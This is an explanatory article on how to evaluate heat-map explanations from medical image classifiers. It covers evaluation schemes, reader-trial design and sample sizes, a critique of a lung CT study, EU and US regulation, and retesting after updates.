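Asking patients what they prefer is less informative. Hekler and Buettner describe a dermatology survey in which explainability mattered more than diagnostic accuracy in patients' choices (26.6% against 20.6%). But in a UK study with citizens' juries, 86% to 92% of participants chose accuracy over explainability for healthcare when they had to pick one.

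### Four schemes for evaluating explanations

The oldest of the schemes compared here ranks tests by how closely they resemble real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation, in which experts do their real task, or part of it, with the explanation.
- Human-grounded evaluation, in which people, often without expertise, do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation.
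- Functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no people and calculates a substitute measure of quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider substitute measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. By this standard, a good deletion score is evidence that a radiologist will decide better only after researchers have shown that methods with better deletion scores also lead to better decisions.

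In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (2022), Jin, Li and colleagues propose five criteria for explanations, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. An explanation should be understandable without technical knowledge, relevant to clinical reasoning, truthful about the model, informative about whether the prediction is right, and fast enough to use. They tested 16 heat-map methods on networks that grade brain tumours on MRI, and 12 of the 16 on networks that look for torn cartilage in the knee. They concluded that all the methods fell short on truthfulness and informativeness.

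Jin and colleagues measured truthfulness with deletion tests, comparing each method's curve with the curve for a random deletion order. The results differed greatly between the two tasks. On the brain scans, the area between the two curves was 0.53 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.22 for Grad-CAM, where 0 means no better than random. On the knee scans, every method scored between −0.05 and 0. The ranking of methods on one task did not significantly predict their ranking on the other, so a hospital can't choose a method from a benchmark on a different kind of scan.

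To test informativeness, Jin and colleagues measured how well each map agreed with medical knowledge when the network was right and when it was wrong. Occlusion best separated right predictions from wrong ones on the brain scans, with median scores of 0.55 and 0.24, but the ranges overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have used the difference. On the knee scans, both medians were 0.20. The verdict on truthfulness is more debatable, since the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed pass mark and several methods clearly beat chance on the brain scans.

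*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) is a 14-item checklist for developing, evaluating and reporting explanations in clinical software. The first item is the explanation's purpose. The next three concern its clinical value (relevance, coherence with medical knowledge, and whether a clinician can act on it), and clinicians rate each on a four-point scale. Another five cover correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness and causal validity. The last five cover what the explanations reveal about the patient's course, bias and the causes of errors, as well as how to interpret the findings and the limitations. The checklist is broad and practical, but Brankovic and colleagues call it provisional, and it sets no general pass marks.

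Le and colleagues' five levels are for prototype networks, and each asks what happens when something changes:

1. If the network also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change when engineers switch the prototypes off?
2. Does a prototype's similarity score fall when they remove the highlighted region?
3. Does the prediction change when they remove the prototype?
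4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

An explanation can pass one level and fail another. For example, a prototype can respond to exactly the region shown but have little influence on the prediction. Le and colleagues examined 26 studies with part- or case-based explanations. None of the studies answered all five questions, and none covered both the second and the third.

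The table compares the schemes on four questions.

| Scheme | Does it match what the model used? | Does it make sense to experts? | Does it separate right from wrong predictions? | Do decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No separate test | People compare explanations | No separate test | Experts do the real task |
| Jin and colleagues | Removal tests and artificial data | Doctors assess the format | Main test of plausibility | No separate test |
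| CLIX-M | Comparison with known answers or experts' markings | Clinicians rate it | Partly, when looking for causes of error | Clinicians rate usefulness for action |
| Le and colleagues | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | No separate test | Level 5 |

No scheme covers all four questions, and none makes retesting at each new hospital a step of its own.

### Should agreement with experts count?

The schemes differ most on whether an explanation should score higher for matching what an expert would have highlighted. CLIX-M counts this match twice, by recommending the hit rate as a measure of both relevance and correctness. It also has clinicians rate how well the explanation fits medical knowledge.

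The best argument for counting plausibility in an explanation's favor is that people can't use what they can't make sense of. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible. *Unifying VXAI* also includes plausibility among its criteria, because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the strongest claim, that plausibility is necessary for every purpose.

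That last claim can't be right for audits, where the most valuable maps are often implausible. In the invented pneumonia example, a hit rate would score the faithful map of the metal marker below the unfaithful map of the haze. Easier acceptance is also a drawback when the prediction is wrong.

Jin and colleagues have a better use for expert agreement. They measure it in order to find out whether it differs between right and wrong predictions, and they reject it as a goal in itself. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and experts review maps from two methods:

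| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible maps among 80 right predictions | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) |
| Sensible maps among 20 wrong predictions | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) |
| Sensible maps overall | 90% | 62% |
| Chance that a prediction with a sensible map is right | 72 in 90, or 80% | 56 in 62, or 90% |
| Chance that a prediction with an odd map is right | 8 in 10, or 80% | 24 in 38, or 63% |

A team that rewards agreement would choose A, although A's maps don't indicate which predictions to trust. B's maps look worse on average but would help a doctor decide which cases to examine again.

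Supporters of plausibility are still right about the format of an explanation, because doctors need to understand what the colours mean and the explanation should refer to things they can examine. Jin and colleagues let clinicians choose the format by how understandable and relevant it is, then choose the method by how truthful and informative it is. Experts can therefore reject a display they can't read, but they shouldn't reject a method because it highlights something they didn't expect.

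### What developers and clinicians expect

Developers and clinicians can work on the same explanation for months with different ideas of what it is for. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of a warning system at a neurological intensive care unit in Switzerland. The system used patient records, not images, to predict delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply that can follow a brain haemorrhage. The researchers surveyed 95 physicians and nurses, ran a focus group and interviewed 11 clinicians and developers.

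They found three differences:

- Developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, and showed them Shapley values for each risk factor. Clinicians wanted to know whether the result made sense for the patient. One physician said of the Shapley values, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician."
- Developers regarded the data as the most reliable source. Clinicians gave more weight to what they could see and test at the bedside, such as whether a patient could still move an arm.
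- Developers hoped to discover new patterns. Clinicians trusted the factors they knew from published studies and were suspicious of others, such as a high white blood cell count.

Clinicians who accept only familiar reasons may dismiss a real discovery, as one physician admitted when the system kept highlighting creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The exploration that developers want could also mislead clinicians. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that a clinician who lowers the creatinine value in the software and sees the risk score fall may think that treating the kidneys would protect the patient's brain. The model had learned only correlations, so its score can't support that conclusion.

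The study covered one hospital, one system and only four developers, so the differences may be smaller or larger elsewhere. It is still a good reason to write down what the explanation is meant to establish before anyone builds it, and not to let either group approve it alone.

### Who should test what

The following sequence combines the four schemes and adds a check at the site where the method will be used. The cheap tests come first, so that a poor method can be ruled out before anyone pays for a trial.

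| Responsible | What they should establish | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The explanation follows the network and is stable | It does no better than a random map |
| Domain experts | Readers agree on what it means, and it looks different when the prediction is wrong | Readers disagree, or right and wrong predictions look alike |
| Human-factors researchers and statisticians | Experts decide better than with the prediction alone | There is no worthwhile gain, or experts catch fewer errors |
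| The hospital or factory | The results hold with its own cases, equipment and screens | Local results contradict the earlier ones |

Engineers should run the faithfulness tests on the network people will use and on the task it will perform. At a minimum, the explanation should change when they randomize the network's weights or ask about another class. In deletion tests, removing the parts of the image that the explanation ranks highest should also lower the network's score faster than removing parts in random order, and this should hold with more than one kind of filling for the removed parts.

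Tests with known answers are harder to arrange. In *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, Hafeez, Memon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 brain-imaging studies and found a shortage of reference explanations. Jin and colleagues created their own by generating artificial brain tumours. In one type of MRI image, the tumour's shape determined the correct grade, and they confirmed that the network relied on that type. On those images, Guided Backpropagation did best, with an average of 49% of its attribution falling on the tumour, compared with 2% for Grad-CAM.

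Brankovic and colleagues recommend measuring stability by recalculating explanations on resampled data and on several networks trained from different random starting points. When two networks' maps differ, engineers can run a deletion test on each network. If each network responds most to deleting the regions highlighted in its own map, the maps may differ because the networks rely on different regions.

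Several domain experts should review the explanations, because individual judgements vary. When neurosurgeons rated heat maps for Jin and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is a common minimum. The experts should not know which predictions were right. Mixing in some maps from other patients would also help. If experts rate these as highly as the patient's own, they are judging how typical a map looks rather than how well it fits the case.

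A review of this kind can be fairly small if it only needs to detect a large difference. If the maps are sensible for 80 of 100 correct predictions and 60 of 100 wrong ones, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take far more cases.

Validation can skip the comparison of right and wrong predictions for maps that only direct attention, like those of the circuit boards, because an inspector can check the marked spot directly. These maps must still lead people to defects they would otherwise miss, and the trial should measure whether they do.

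The hospital or factory can begin with a silent phase, in which the system runs but staff don't see its output. This shows how often the model is wrong there and whether its explanation maps still differ between right and wrong predictions. The maps need their own check because their relationship to errors can reverse from one hospital to another.

Faithfulness is still worth testing even if the trial shows that people decide better with explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the text classifier with random highlights shows that an unfaithful explanation can help. But without knowing why it helps, nobody can say whether it will keep helping after an update or at another hospital. A faithful explanation gives some reason to expect that it will, though this still needs checking.

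### Designing the trial

The trial should randomly assign readers to one of three groups. All three see the same predictions, and the groups differ in what accompanies them:

- The prediction-only group sees no map.
- The real-map group sees the explanation.
- The sham-map group sees a map that looks similar but contains no information about the case, such as one from another patient with the same predicted finding.

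Researchers need the sham map because any overlay might make readers look longer or trust the system more. If real and sham maps improve decisions equally, the improvement doesn't come from the explanation's content, and a reminder to look twice might work as well. If sham maps make readers accept more wrong predictions, the appearance of an explanation is enough to cause over-reliance. Researchers should use sham maps only on old cases whose diagnosis is known, never in patient care.

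Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the AI's explanations with ones that people produce. For a fourth group, a radiologist could outline the important area on each image by hand. If even these outlines don't help, a better heat-map method probably won't either.

The wrong predictions should be many different real errors made by the model, including systematic ones such as repeated mistakes on bedside X-rays. Several hospitals should supply both the images and the readers.

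Before the trial, researchers should register the main outcomes and the smallest effect that would matter. The most informative outcomes are the share of correct predictions that readers follow and the share of wrong ones they catch, reported separately. Missed disease and false alarms also need separate figures. Trust and satisfaction can be secondary outcomes, but higher trust should not count as success.

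### How many readings a trial needs

Wrong predictions determine the size of the trial, because they are the scarcest cases. Suppose readers catch 60% of the model's errors without maps, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45% with maps. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of readings with wrong advice in each group is

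$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.60, $p_2$ is 0.45, and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.525. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risk and chance of detection. The top of the fraction is (1.384 + 0.588)², or about 3.89, and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives 173 readings. If the model is wrong in a fifth of cases, each group needs 173 ÷ 0.2 = 865 readings.

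Detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials. Showing that maps are safe does too, because finding no significant harm in a small trial doesn't rule out harm. The last two rows below assume that maps actually make no difference to the 60%.

| Aim | Readings with wrong advice, per group | All readings, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 60% to 45% | 173 | 865 |
| Detect a fall from 60% to 52.5% | 686 | 3,430 |
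| Rule out a fall of 10 points or more | 377 | 1,885 |
| Rule out a fall of 5 points or more | 1,507 | 7,535 |

These figures treat every reading as independent, but readings by the same person are related. A cautious radiologist catches many errors and a trusting one catches few. If each reader sees $m$ wrong predictions and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

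$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each reader sees 50 images, 10 of them with wrong predictions, and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The first trial in the table then needs about 329 readings with wrong advice per group, or 33 readers per group instead of 18. If the researchers compare the real maps with both no map and sham maps, and halve the accepted false-positive risk for each comparison, they need about 40 readers per group.

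More readers can't make up for too few images. If all 120 of these readers see the same ten wrong predictions, one unusual X-ray can still distort the result. It is better to collect a hundred or more wrong predictions and show different selections to different readers.

Researchers can reduce the number of readings needed in two ways. One is to include a higher share of wrong predictions. Raising it from a fifth to a third cuts the readings from 865 to 519, but readers may notice how often the model fails and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The other is to show each reader some images with maps and others without, in random order, so that differences between cautious and trusting readers largely cancel out. However, what readers learn from the maps may affect how they treat predictions without them.

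### Three radiologists and 912 CT images

A lung cancer study shows that results can look impressive without these precautions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images twice, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. Nady and colleagues credit the maps with both improvements.

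The radiologists had already seen every image when the maps appeared, so memory and practice could explain much of the gain in speed and some of the gain in accuracy. A random order or a long gap between the two readings would have reduced this problem.

The study also had no group of radiologists who saw the network's predictions without the maps. On the study's 912 test images, the network missed seven cancers and raised no false alarms, an accuracy of 99.2%. If the radiologists read these same images, copying the network would have produced most of the improvement. A map with a bright spot on a nodule can reveal the network's answer even if the screen doesn't state it.

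Seven wrong predictions and three readers would give only 21 readings with wrong advice, too few to show whether the maps led the radiologists to accept errors. The test images also came from 24 patients, about 38 images each, and images of the same lungs are far from independent.

The maps usually pointed to the right place, with the hottest point inside the radiologists' markings in 91% of cases. Testing whether they improve decisions would require a different trial, preferably at hospitals where the model makes more mistakes.

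### What the law asks of explanations

A manufacturer can probably sell an image classifier in the EU or the United States without a trial of this kind. Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on explanations:

- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
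- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

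Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Articles 13 and 14 are meant to cover such software, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public services or sorting emergency patients by urgency. When a classifier reads a patient's X-ray, the patient will therefore often have no right to an explanation under Article 86, though other laws may provide that right.

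As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Manufacturers and hospitals should check the amended text for the dates that apply to them.

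None of the three articles requires evidence that an explanation is faithful or improves decisions. A manufacturer could describe its heat maps accurately in the instructions without running a deletion test. EU medical device law does require clinical evidence for claimed benefits, so a manufacturer would need evidence to claim that the maps improve diagnosis, but it can avoid this requirement by showing the maps without making the claim.

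The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for less. Hekler and Buettner report that its draft guidance of January 2025 calls transparency and explainability "important factors" but does not make them mandatory. FDA guidance is also not legally binding. About 96.7% of AI devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis in which only 22 of 521 authorised AI devices had been through a randomised trial.

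US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so adding a heat map doesn't free a classifier from FDA oversight.

Hospitals can ask for more than regulators do. A purchasing contract could require the vendor to report the results of the faithfulness tests, the number of wrong predictions in any reader study, and the effect of showing the explanation compared with showing the prediction alone.

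### Retesting after updates

An update can invalidate earlier results even if accuracy stays the same, because a retrained network may rely on different evidence. The explanation can also change without the network, for example when a supplier replaces the baseline image or the colour scale. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours, scale or layout | Experts' understanding, and the trial if readers may interpret the display differently |
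| New explanation method or settings | Engineers' tests and experts' review, and the trial if the maps look or behave differently |
| Retrained network | Engineers' tests, experts' review and local checks, and the trial if the model makes different kinds of errors |
| New scanner or type of patient | Local checks, and engineers' tests on the new images |

Engineers can automate much of this by keeping a fixed set of images, including known errors and images with planted markers. After every update, they rerun the tests and compare the new explanation maps with the old ones. Someone should explain any large change before clinicians see the new version, even though the change may not be a fault. The set also needs new cases from time to time, or developers may end up tuning the system to it.

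A model needs retesting after an update even if the update makes it more accurate. If its error rate falls from 20% to 5%, readers may become less watchful, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. A trial of the older version can't show how many of these errors readers would catch.

Regulators already have procedures that could include such tests. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will validate them. The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first one. A manufacturer could include tests of its explanations in these plans and set limits beyond which it would withdraw the maps but keep the predictions in use.
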